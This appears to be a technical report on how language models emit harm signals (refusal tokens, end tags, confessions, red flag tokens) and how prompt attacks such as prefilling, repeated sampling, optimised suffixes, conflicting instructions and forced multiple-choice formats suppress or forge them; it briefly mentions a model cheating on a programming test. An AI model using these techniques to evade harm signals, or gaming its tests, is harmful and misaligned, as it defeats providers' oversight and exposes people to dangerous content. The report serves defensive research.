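# Prompt attacks on the harm signals a language model emits about its own answers

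## What a model-emitted harm signal is

A harm signal is any output a language model uses to mark a request, or its own answer, as harmful so that software can act on it. It can be a reserved symbol in the middle of an answer, a tag after the last sentence, or a field in a data record. Companies that run chatbots also train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate models to filter traffic. A harm signal takes less computation than a separate filter model because the model that writes the answer also produces the signal. But this means the user's prompt influences both the answer and the signal, which prompt attacks exploit.

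### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For a text x and a token i with logit z_i:

p(i | x) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a token that means "stop". Everything the model has written so far is therefore input for what it writes next. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

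Suppose a model has finished an answer and written "harm:", and that the next token can only be "yes", with a logit of 2, or "no", with a logit of 0. The formula gives "yes" a probability of 88% and "no" 12%. If something earlier in the conversation lowers the logit of "yes" to −2, "yes" falls to 12% and "no" rises to 88%. The verdict is an ordinary token, so its probability depends on all the tokens before it, including the ones the user typed.

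Vocabularies also include special tokens, which represent structure instead of words. The guide to harmony, the format OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on, lists seven. They mark where a message begins and ends, where its heading ends and its content begins, which channel it belongs to, what type of data a tool call carries, when the model calls a tool, and when it has finished. A chat that appears on screen as separate boxes reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with special tokens between the turns.

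This single run of tokens is a security problem. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form. Harmony ranks the system message above the developer's instructions and the developer's instructions above the user's, and the model applies this ranking when instructions conflict. But the ranking is learned behaviour, and nothing in the arithmetic above stops a user's words from changing the probability of a token that the developer cares about.

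### The model, the reader and the action

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output, for instance by defeating refusals. When a jailbreak works, the provider's software receives the harmful answer with nothing to distinguish it from an ordinary one. A harm signal is meant to mark the harmful text as the model writes it, which gives the provider a second chance to stop it after the refusal has failed.

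The running example is an assistant whose model ends every answer with a field, "harm: yes" or "harm: no". The reader, a piece of software between the model and the user, looks for the field, strips it, and acts on its value. After a bread recipe, the field holds "no" and the user sees only the recipe. After instructions for a nerve agent, it should hold "yes", and the reader withholds the answer.

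The signal is useful only if its reader sees the answer before the user does. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the model produces a flag token, a reserved vocabulary item, when content is harmful. Its key assumption is that the provider examines the output and filters out special tokens before the user sees it. Many chat services, however, display words as the model produces them. If the harm field came at the very end, such a service would show the whole answer before the verdict, so it would have to hold the text back or move the field earlier.

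The reader also needs a rule for a missing field. If an answer hits a length limit before it reaches the field, a reader that blocks only on "yes" would let it through. Existing tools can partly fix this. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to a feature that makes a model's answer conform to a template, states that required fields will be present and that a field with a fixed list of values will hold one of them. Fields come out in the order the developer lists them, so the developer can also choose whether the verdict comes before or after the answer. The field can still hold the wrong value, however. The guarantee also has exceptions, and OpenAI tells developers to write code for answers that break off early and for refusals, which need not follow the template.

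A system can read either the word the model emits or the probability the model gives to "yes". When that probability is 88%, about one draw in eight still produces "no", and a system that reads only the word lets those answers through. A system that blocks whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds, say, 5% catches them, but it also raises more false alarms, meaning harm signals on harmless content. Xhonneux and colleagues read the probability.

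Commercial services already return similar signals. When a model refuses a request under Structured Outputs, the response contains a field named "refusal", which the developer's code can check. This field is a harm signal in the broad sense because it marks a request the model declined, but it doesn't flag harmful answers that the model does write. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a stop reason, also named "refusal", that its service returns when classifiers monitoring the output intervene. This signal comes from the classifiers, which are separate models that label text, rather than from the model that writes the answer.

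Blocking is the simplest action, but the provider can also log the exchange or escalate it to a human reviewer. NIST lists logging among the defences against prompt attacks because it lets a provider notice attempts, repair the weakness behind them and ban the people responsible. Such sanctions can also affect people other than the one who typed the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on 20 October 2026 the company introduced profiles that let a business reselling access identify its end customers, so that a safety measure can apply to one customer instead of the whole organisation. When sanctions depend on a signal, a wrong "yes" does more harm than the loss of one answer.

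### What an attacker wants

This report covers what NIST calls direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's primary user and works through ordinary queries. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads while working for an innocent user. Both attacks exploit the model's use of one channel for instructions and data, but they have different victims and remedies.

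One aim of an attack is suppression, which means making the model give harmful content without the signal that should accompany it. In the running example, the model writes the dangerous text and then writes "harm: no" or omits the field. The prompt causes the model itself to output the wrong verdict.

Another is forging, which means making the reader receive a signal that does not reflect the model's own assessment. Because the reader matches text, it cannot distinguish the model's assessment from a user's words that the model copied into the place where the reader expects the field. An ordinary phrase like "harm: no" is easier to forge than a special token, since any user can type the phrase, while a careful provider can prevent typed text from becoming a special token.

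An attacker can forge a "no" to get a harmful answer past the reader, or a "yes" to get a harmless one blocked. A false "yes" can do more than block the attacker's own answer when many people share an account that the provider might suspend, or when human reviewers have to open every alarm. Used this way, it belongs to the class that NIST's taxonomy calls availability breakdown, in which the attacker tries to disrupt other people's access to a system. Suppression and the false "no" belong to misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants output that the system's owner has tried to prevent.

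The remaining aim is to get harmful help without setting off the signal. For example, a user might ask a series of questions that are each harmless on their own and combine the answers himself. The model's "no" is then a fair judgement of each answer, and the reader processes each one correctly. Making the field harder to tamper with does not prevent this, because the user never tampers with it.

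### What an attacker has to work with

How much an attacker can do depends on what the provider gives them access to. Xhonneux and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, and most work on harm signals fits their scheme.

With black-box access, the lowest level, the user sends text through a website or programming interface and gets text back, but cannot see probabilities or control the software around the model.

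In a grey-box setting, the user may also be able to supply the opening words of the answer or see token probabilities. Xhonneux and colleagues let the user see probabilities for ordinary tokens only, which hides the flag token. That precaution would fail in the running example, because "yes" and "no" are ordinary words. NIST adds two settings that some services expose. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and a logit bias is a number added to the score of a chosen token. If a provider let users apply a logit bias to the harm signal, they could turn the signal on or off. NIST suggests limiting these settings, the probabilities returned and the number of queries, but acknowledges that such limits also take something away from legitimate users.

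The next level up is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the customer supplies. Some providers sell this as a service. An attacker with this access can alter the model itself, including its tendency to emit the signal.

In the white-box setting, which gives the attacker the most access, he holds the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and runs it on his own machine. A flag has no effect there unless he installs something that reads it. Xhonneux and colleagues exclude this setting because the harmful text is just as usable with a flag in it as without. This is especially true of their own method, which deliberately trains the model to keep the answer after the flag close to what the original model would have written. The attacker can simply delete a flag, whereas he has to overcome a refusal before he gets any harmful text to use.

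For harm signals, fine-tuning services and open weights belong in separate categories, though NIST puts both under "model control" because both let an attacker change the model's parameters. A model altered through a fine-tuning service still runs on the provider's computers, behind the provider's reader, and the provider can test or retrain it before anyone gets an answer.

Prefilling is one of four attack methods that recur in the experiments on these signals. The user supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from them. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an opening that sounds like agreement makes a refusal less likely. Prefilling began as a convenience. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended starting the answer with an opening brace so that the model would skip the pleasantries and go straight to structured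 data. Access to prefilling is narrowing in places. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, requests that use it can return an error. Where prefilling is available, it matters whether the reader also checks the words that the user supplied, as Xhonneux and colleagues let theirs do.

Repeated sampling is the simplest of the four. The attacker keeps sending the same request until chance produces the answer he wants. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed up to 16 tries per request. If each try independently had a 12% chance of producing "no" in the field, 16 tries would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. A reader that uses the probability of "yes" is much less exposed to this attack. Logging also helps, because the attacker will usually have several attempts flagged before one gets through.

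An optimised suffix is text, found by an automated search, that an attacker adds to a request to change the model's behaviour. The search tries many candidates and keeps those that score best on some target, often the likelihood that the answer opens with agreement. The resulting suffix may look like gibberish. It can also carry over from one model to another, as NIST notes, so an attacker may run the search on a model with public weights and use the suffix against a closed one.

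An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, and it may use any of the other methods. In the running example, the attacker would know that a field follows every answer and would target both the refusal and the field. Older jailbreaks written to defeat refusals are a weaker test because their inventors had no reason to target anything after the answer. Results also depend on what counts as success. Xhonneux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the model refuses or the flag's probability passes a threshold, so an attack has to defeat both. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in an unblocked harmful answer, and each study judges harm in its own way.

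## How a model is trained to flag its own answers

A model can emit a harm signal before, during or after its answer. At the start, it can base the signal only on the user's request, while at the end it can also use the complete answer, but by then it has already written any harmful text. Researchers have trained signals for both positions, and one group has trained a flag that can appear at any point.

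### Before the answer: refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to emit the signal before its answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a model whose weights Meta publishes, on example requests with answers. Each answer was preceded by one of two new tokens, "refuse" if it declined the request and "respond" if it did not, so the model learned to predict the token and the kind of text that goes with it. The token and the text usually agree, but this isn't guaranteed, so Jain and colleagues counted refusals by having a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge the text itself. On their main test, they labelled 150 answers by hand, and the larger model agreed with them about 91% of the time.

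The token lets the developer adjust the model's refusal rate after training. The model assigns "refuse" a probability, and the software inserts the token whenever that probability exceeds a threshold T. If a borderline request gives "refuse" a probability of 0.3, the model answers when T is 0.5 and refuses when T is 0.2. Without the token, the developer would have to change the mix of training examples and train the model again.

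Jain and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar-looking requests that it should answer. Lowering the threshold T increased both correct and mistaken refusals. The model balanced the two better than one trained without the token, provided its training data included some similar-looking requests that it should answer. About 1,000 of these were enough alongside roughly 10,000 refusals.

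The "refuse" token covers more than harm. The dataset behind this experiment has five categories of request to refuse, and only one is safety. Others include incomplete questions and requests for things the model cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. With a low threshold, the model emits "refuse" and corrects the mistake. A reader that treated the token as a harm signal would raise a false alarm here. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate token for each category, so a reader could act on the safety token alone.

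But even a safety token describes what the model is about to do, which limits its use against jailbreaks. If a prompt persuades the model to help with a nerve agent, the model will probably start with "respond", the same token that precedes a bread recipe. The signal then fails along with the refusal, although a harm signal is meant to catch harmful answers that the model didn't refuse to give. The probability of "refuse" might still be higher than usual, and someone monitoring the model could check for that, but Jain and colleagues designed the token to adjust refusals, not to detect compliance.

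### After the answer: tags and requested fields

An end tag avoids this problem because it describes the answer. *Self-Guard* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to end its answers with the tag "harmful" or "harmless". Even after a jailbreak succeeds, the model can still label its answer correctly. STShield also puts its verdict at the end, and adds training against attacks.

Putting the harm token at the end lets the model judge the answer it has actually written. An alarming question about poisons may get only first aid advice and a phone number, and the answer to an innocent-looking chemistry question may become dangerous several paragraphs in. A model that emits the token at the start cannot tell these cases apart because it has not written the answer yet. The drawback of putting the token at the end is that the whole signal depends on one prediction at one position.

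A developer who cannot train the model can still ask for a verdict in the system message. The "harm: yes" or "harm: no" field from the running example could be requested this way. The model then relies on what it has already learned about the word "harmful", which may be a lot. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) asked a model a yes-or-no question about a finished text in a second call, without training it for the task, and reported that this filtered out virtually all the harmful answers. But that model saw the text without the conversation that led to it. A requested field comes after the user's entire prompt, so the result does not apply to it.

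Training also gives the developer a probability of harm to calibrate. In a comparison of ways to control refusals, Jain and colleagues note that a system message can steer different types of refusal without retraining, but doesn't give the probability that a refusal is needed. Asking the model to fill in a harm field is slightly better, because software with access to token probabilities can read the probability of "yes". But no training has tied that probability to harm, so the developer would have to collect labelled answers, see what values the model gives them and choose a threshold, then do this again whenever the wording of the instruction changed.

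### On request: confessions

The model can also report on its conduct in a separate text after the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof-of-concept method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, and the resulting model confesses when asked, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

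The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains that, 25% of the time, the researchers had GPT-5 follow its task with a confession, a report on whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. A summary of the research, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, adds that the confession is rewarded separately from the main answer.

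Separating the rewards keeps training from penalizing honest reports. Suppose a model gets a point for passing a programming test by cheating. If it lost that point for reporting honestly, training would make honest reports rarer. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point for the test and gets another for reporting that it cheated.

A confession is a less specific harm signal than an end tag because it concerns compliance. A model that ignored a word limit in a bread recipe would also have something to confess, so blocking an answer whenever the model confessed would block many harmless answers. A confession also takes extra text and arrives only after the answer is complete. OpenAI presents the method as a way to monitor deployed systems and improve training, and it suits those uses better than blocking answers in real time.

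### Anywhere in the answer: the red flag token

Xhonneux and colleagues, who presented their work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, wanted a signal that could appear as soon as an answer turned harmful. Their method starts from an existing chat model and keeps an unchanged copy as a reference. Each model they used has special tokens that its makers reserved but never used, so the researchers made one of them the flag without enlarging the vocabulary.

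The training uses two sets of examples. The harmless set contains 5,000 ordinary requests with answers. The harmful set contains requests from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, with 32 answers that help with each one. The researchers generated these answers by altering a model's internal activations so that it would not refuse. For every harmful answer, the software picks a random position, cuts the answer there and inserts the flag.

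Three quantities go into the loss, the number that training aims to minimize. In the formulas below, x is the request, y the answer, y_<j the part of the answer before position j, and F the flag. The model in training assigns probabilities p_θ, and the unchanged reference copy assigns p_ref.

The flag term makes the model produce the flag in harmful answers:

L_flag = −Σ_{j=k…i} log p_θ(F | x, y_<j)

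The negative logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and 6.9 when it is one in a thousand. The term is therefore large when the model writes harmful text and assigns the flag a low probability. It covers every position from k to i, where k is a minimum offset. If k is 16, for example, the term does not penalize the model for leaving out the flag in the first 16 tokens.

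The continuation term keeps the flag from changing the rest of the answer:

D_after = KL( p_θ(y_≥i | x, y_<i, F) ‖ p_ref(y_≥i | x, y_<i) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. For two distributions p and q over tokens t, it is Σ_t p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), which is 0 when they are identical. Here it compares what the trained model would write after the flag with what the reference model would write at the same point without one. The model is trained to carry on with a harmful answer after flagging it because the aim is to change the model as little as possible. Inserting a flag changes one token, while training a model to refuse means replacing the whole harmful answer, and such large changes can damage its other abilities.

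The harmless term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary requests:

D_harmless = KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_ref(y | x) )

The penalty for diverging from the reference model also reduces false alarms. The reference model gives a reserved token almost no probability, so any probability that the trained model gives the flag in a harmless answer, such as a bread recipe, adds to the divergence. If the reference model gives the token a one-in-a-million chance and the trained model gives it 1%, the token alone adds about 0.09 to the divergence at that step.

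The complete loss is a weighted sum, with the weights that Xhonneux and colleagues used for all their models:

L = 8 · D_harmless + 1 · D_after + 3 · L_flag

None of the terms makes a harmful answer more likely, so a developer can add the flag to a model that has already learned to refuse without losing the refusals.

Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens, numbered from 0, and the software draws the random position i = 12 with no minimum offset. The flag term then applies at positions 0 to 12, and the continuation term covers the 88 tokens from position 12 onwards. The next time this answer comes up, the draw may be 3 or 40. Because the amount of harmful text before the flag varies, the model cannot learn to tie the flag to one fixed position. Xhonneux and colleagues tried drawing every position with equal probability, but settled on a geometric distribution, which favours early positions.

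The researchers also considered applying the flag term only at position i. Applying it at every position up to i trains the model to produce the flag immediately after the user's request, before it has written any of its answer. The flag then partly reflects the request, and becomes more likely even when the model goes on to refuse. Applying the term at every position up to i still gave better results, so they kept that version and gave the Mistral model an offset of 16 tokens to limit this side effect.

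With a probability of one half, training also hides the request and the earlier part of the answer while the model predicts the text after the flag. The model must then rely on the flag alone, so the flag's internal representation has to carry information about the harmful answer. Hiding the earlier text every time would have made training less stable.

### Reading the probability of the flag

A trained model may raise the flag's probability in a harmful answer and still rarely write the flag. If the probability is 0.001 at each of 200 steps, the chance that the flag never appears is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Checking only for the written flag would therefore catch about 18% of such answers, while blocking whenever the flag's probability reaches 0.001 would catch them all.

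Xhonneux and colleagues describe two ways to make the flag more sensitive. One is a logit bias b on the flag:

p(F | x) = exp(z_F + b) / ( exp(z_F + b) + Σ_{j≠F} exp(z_j) )

The software still draws tokens at random, but the flag comes up more often. The other method leaves the scores unchanged and compares the flag's probability with a threshold at each step. Xhonneux and colleagues chose the threshold because it worked well and was simpler. The following table compares the two methods on a harmful answer and a harmless one, each 200 tokens long, assuming for simplicity that the flag's probability stays the same throughout.

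| Probability of the flag at each step | Flagged by sampling | Flagged by sampling with b = 3 | Flagged by a threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (harmful answer) | 18% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.0001 (harmless answer) | 2% | 33% | 0% |

With a bias of 3, the model flags nearly all the harmful answers, but it also flags a third of the harmless ones. When the software samples, small probabilities of a flag add up over a long answer, and the bias increases all of them. The threshold cleanly separates the harmful answers from the harmless ones.

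In practice, the flag's probability varies from token to token, and a single brief jump can be enough for a threshold to block an answer. If the probability jumps to 0.002 for one token of a harmless answer, a threshold of 0.001 always blocks the answer, whereas sampling at that token would produce the flag once in 500 tries. Such jumps are more likely in long answers. The right threshold therefore depends on the model and on the kind of text it usually writes. Xhonneux and colleagues set it at 0.001 for the Llama and Phi models and 0.01 for Mistral. Training pushes the flag's probability towards 1 in harmful text, so these low thresholds suggest that many of the answers they wanted to catch raised it only slightly.

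A provider that reads the flag's probability can stop an answer when that probability reaches the threshold, without the flag entering the text. The model then seldom has to continue after a flag, so the continuation term matters less than it does for a provider that lets the model write the flag, logs it and allows the conversation to go on.

### How the red flag token performed

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the method on three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. They used 159 harmful requests from the test portion of HarmBench and 159 harmless ones, 40 of which imitated HarmBench's wording. They counted either a flag or a refusal as a success, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether a response was a refusal.

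They compared the flag with the unmodified models and with two alternatives. The first, continuous adversarial training (CAT), trains a model to refuse while software perturbs its internal representation of the prompt. The second, adapted from the refusal token, is a version of the flag that always comes first in the answer.

The flag stopped nearly all prefilling and repeated-sampling attacks on all three models. On Llama, CAT mostly failed to produce a refusal when the prefilled answer began with agreement, but a model trained to flag its answers can still emit the flag later in the answer.

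The models also scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and on harmless prompts. CAT lost 4% on the harmless prompts because it refused too many.

The flag at the first position did only slightly worse than the randomly placed one against prefilling and sampling, so most of the protection against these attacks seems to come from having a flag and reading its probability. Random placement helped more in a different test, where the attacker could fine-tune the model.

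For that test, Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag training in a LoRA module, a small set of weight changes that a provider can add to a model or remove. The attacker fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples to undo its safety training, and the provider then added the module to the altered model. The randomly placed flag still identified harmful answers, but the first-position version performed poorly, even when the researchers applied its module more than once. A CAT module restored some refusals but had no adjustable threshold. The two kinds of module worked well together.

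The order favours the defence here because the attacker finishes training before the provider adds the flag, but a provider who runs a fine-tuning service controls that order. The module also largely preserved the gains from legitimate fine-tuning. The original model scored 24.1% on a test of school mathematics, and fine-tuning on similar problems raised this to 61.0%. The fine-tuned model scored 62.2% with the module and 59.4% with the module applied twice.

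The flag also worked in conversations longer than its training examples, each of which contained only one request and one answer. Xhonneux and colleagues took 50 harmless chats of different lengths and put a harmful request at the end of each. The flag's probability was no lower in longer chats, with or without prefilling. The longest chat was only about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text.

The flag was less reliable against attacks with access to the model's weights. One such attack removes the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations that refusals depend on. Llama still raised the flag after this, but the attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the attack's many settings or differences in the original models' safety properties. The same technique had produced the harmful answers in the training data, so Mistral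 and Phi failed to flag a kind of text they had been trained on. Their flags may depend on some of the same internal mechanisms as refusals, so that an attack on one would weaken the other, but the experiment did not test this.

The other attack of this kind works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The attacker adjusts these numbers directly, which allows much finer changes than any typed prompt could make. The attack extracted coherent harmful answers from Mistral, but it tended to produce incoherent text on Llama, so that result is hard to interpret. Xhonneux and colleagues regard both attacks as a worst-case check, but conclude that the flag should not be the only safeguard for capable models in critical applications.

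Versions of the paper differ in which automated prompt searches they test. One leaves out optimised suffixes, on the ground that such searches had failed to break even unmodified models such as Llama. Another includes GCG, a suffix search that uses the model's weights, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The flag did very well against PAIR. Against GCG it improved only somewhat on the unmodified models, and the first-position flag fell further behind.

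These results don't measure how well the flag would work against an attacker who was trying to avoid it. GCG and the embedding attack were both aimed at getting an agreeable answer and didn't take the flag's probability into account, yet the flag still sometimes failed against them. An adaptive attack would aim for both a harmful answer and a low flag probability, and could be expected to succeed at least as often. The near-perfect results against prefilling and sampling have the same limitation.

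The results also call for some caution because the test set was small. Even a perfect score on 159 requests would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%. The harmful test requests also came from the same collection as those used in training. As Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge, what the flag treats as harmful depends on its training examples, and a kind of harm that HarmBench leaves out might not raise the flag at all.

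## Suppressing the signal

When a model signals harm by generating a flag token, a prompt can suppress the signal without changing the flag's logit. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so making another token much more likely makes the flag less likely. Suppose the flag has a logit of 0 and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 99. The flag's probability is then 1/100, or 1%. If an instruction raises the logit of one ordinary token to 9.2, the total rises to about 10,000 and the flag's probability falls to about 0.01%. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1% would catch the first case and miss the second.

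A field with a fixed set of values is less exposed to this. In the running example, once the text contains "harm:", the reader can compare the two permitted values and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

p(yes | yes or no) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_no − z_yes))

With logits of 2 and 0, the result is 88% however likely the other tokens are. But the comparison doesn't help if the prompt changes the logits of "yes" and "no", or if the model never writes "harm:". A prompt can cause these failures by giving conflicting instructions, requiring a certain format, or controlling where the model's answer starts or stops.

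### Competing instructions

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of why prompts can switch off refusals. Chat models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these objectives can conflict. According to Wei and colleagues, a prompt can exploit the conflict in two steps. First, it gives a harmless-looking instruction that makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and the model follows it because training penalized refusing harmless instructions. Then, once the model has begun an answer, its training on ordinary text makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. When the researchers changed the instructions to invite a refusal instead of ruling it out, the harmful answers stopped. They argued that larger models would not solve the problem because the conflict lies in the training objectives.

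Their experiments used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are now several generations old. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, on risky requests in Chinese. Plain requests led to unsafe answers about 1.8% of the time on average. Adding instructions not to refuse or give warnings raised the rate to 6.2% (134 of 2,150 answers).

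Neither study included a harm signal, but the same conflict can arise with one. In the running example, the developer uses the system message to request a harm field after every answer, but a user may request a reply that contains only computer code, and the model cannot follow both instructions. A flag should be somewhat easier to preserve than a refusal, because the model can flag an answer and then continue it, without the abrupt reversal that its training makes less likely. Still, if the model produces the field only because the system message requests it, the field depends on the model ranking the developer's instructions above the user's. Training the model to produce the signal removes that dependence, although the user's words still affect the signal's probability.

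The provider can also have the reader pause the model at a fixed point, add "harm:" to a copy of the text and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The user can no longer get the model to omit the field, because the reader adds it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tests this idea using refusals as the signal. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation and adds the special tokens that normally open the model's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens on the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues. The added tokens tend to bring out a refusal because safety training consists largely of refusals that come right after them. In another version, the model writes nothing on the copy, and the software uses a probe, a small classifier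 that reads the model's internal activations at the added tokens.

The researchers tried four automated prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and checked the answer every 25 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the attacks succeeded more than half the time without the checks and 2% of the time with the probe. The version that writes out a refusal did less well, but it beat a model trained to refuse in the middle of an answer. All four attacks are older than the defence. An adaptive attack would need to keep the model from refusing at every checkpoint. This is harder than suppressing a single field, but the user's prompt can influence every check because each copy contains it.

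Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, the written refusals stopped 6.2% of Gemma's answers and the probe stopped 0.4%. Asking the model whether its answer so far was harmful stopped 20.6%. Both versions of the method had false alarm rates of at most 1.8% on ordinary tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

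The probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check because it reuses the computation already done for the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a separate classifier, which has to read the whole text again, could take nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer. Either check requires the provider to control the software that runs the model, since users running the model themselves could remove the check.

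### Formats that leave no place for the signal

If a user demands that the whole answer be a single letter, the model cannot add an end tag or a harm field without breaking the format. Less extreme formats can also weaken refusals. When Yang and colleagues demanded code-like fields, 259 of 1,074 answers (24%) were unsafe, compared with about 10% when they demanded a literary or report style for the same underlying requests. The 24% is not directly comparable with the earlier 6.2%, because these requests were all phrased as statements, while the test of instructions not to refuse also included questions.

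In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to refuse. GPT-4o judged the answers using differently worded prompts, and people settled the cases where its verdicts differed. When only answers with concrete harmful details counted as successes, the average success rate rose from about 5% for open-ended questions to just over 50% for the most effective forced-choice format.

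The models differed widely. On the human-written Chinese questions, the broader attack success rate, which also counts answers that endorse or justify a harmful option, rose from 1.0% to 31.0% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but reached only 1.7% for GPT-5. On questions written by language models, GPT-5's rate went as high as 82.7%, so its low rate on the human-written set does not show that it resists the attack in general.

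#### Inside the model

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens inside the model. They used WMDP, a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlike the questions in Chen's study, each has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers also made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options and rewording it where necessary. They gave both versions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, sampling ten answers per open-ended question from Llama and eight from Qwen.

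The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version of a question, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time. They chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused. The models therefore had knowledge that they used in the multiple-choice format but withheld in open-ended answers.

Epifantsev and colleagues tracked how a refusal forms by using the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I cannot". This refusal proxy works well for Llama, where 99.5% of refusals and only 1.7% of other answers began with that token. A language model processes text in successive layers, and a method called the tuned lens estimates from each layer which token the model will produce. With open-ended questions, the refusal proxy rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct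 letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal proxy stayed near zero.

The researchers then measured how closely the model's activations matched the refusal direction. They calculated this direction r by averaging the activations h for requests that the model refused and subtracting the average for requests that it answered:

r = mean(h | refused) − mean(h | answered)

The cosine similarity between a question's activations and this direction is

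cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For hazardous questions that Llama usually refused, it was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice version. The multiple-choice scores were close to the score for harmless requests, about 0.03, and far below the score for a set of plainly harmful ones, about 0.34.

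Another experiment tested whether choosing a letter interferes with refusing. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. The researchers disabled the ten heads that contributed most to the scores of the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal proxy rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers had little effect. The selected heads therefore suppress refusals, but they explain only part of the effect, since the model was still much more likely to give a letter than to refuse.

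The instruction to reply with a single letter suppressed Llama's refusal proxy. On questions Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the proxy was about 0.5 when the model was given the question and its options without this instruction, and about 0.05 with it. The effect was the same whether the instruction came in the system message or from the user, so a developer who requires a rigid format could suppress refusals by accident.

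Removing the options also weakened the attack. When Chen and colleagues did this but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, the attack success rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that suppression is strongest when a prompt gives options and requires the model to choose one.

The internal evidence comes from only two small models and is much weaker for Qwen. Qwen refused few of the open-ended questions, its similarities to the refusal direction were all close to zero, and disabling its answer-selecting heads did not bring refusals back. Refusals also did not return in Llama when a system message required a letter as the answer.

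The study also measured refusals, and neither model had been trained to emit a flag, so we can only infer how its results apply to flags. If a flag depends on the same internal mechanisms as a refusal, demanding a single-letter answer would probably suppress both. A flag that tracks harmfulness might still appear, since other research has found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

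#### Giving the signal a place

The most direct remedy is to let the model refuse within the format. Chen and colleagues added refusal as a fifth option in their English questions.

| Model | Attack success rate with four harmful options | With a refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
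| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Llama chose the new option only 2% of the time. In a small pilot, the researchers fine-tuned it on 420 questions in the same format, 210 harmful ones paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones. The attack success rate on 60 new Chinese questions fell from 65% to 0%, and Llama refused none of 60 harmless ones. An earlier attempt without the harmless examples had taught it to refuse multiple-choice questions in general. With only 60 test questions, the true attack success rate could still be almost 5%.

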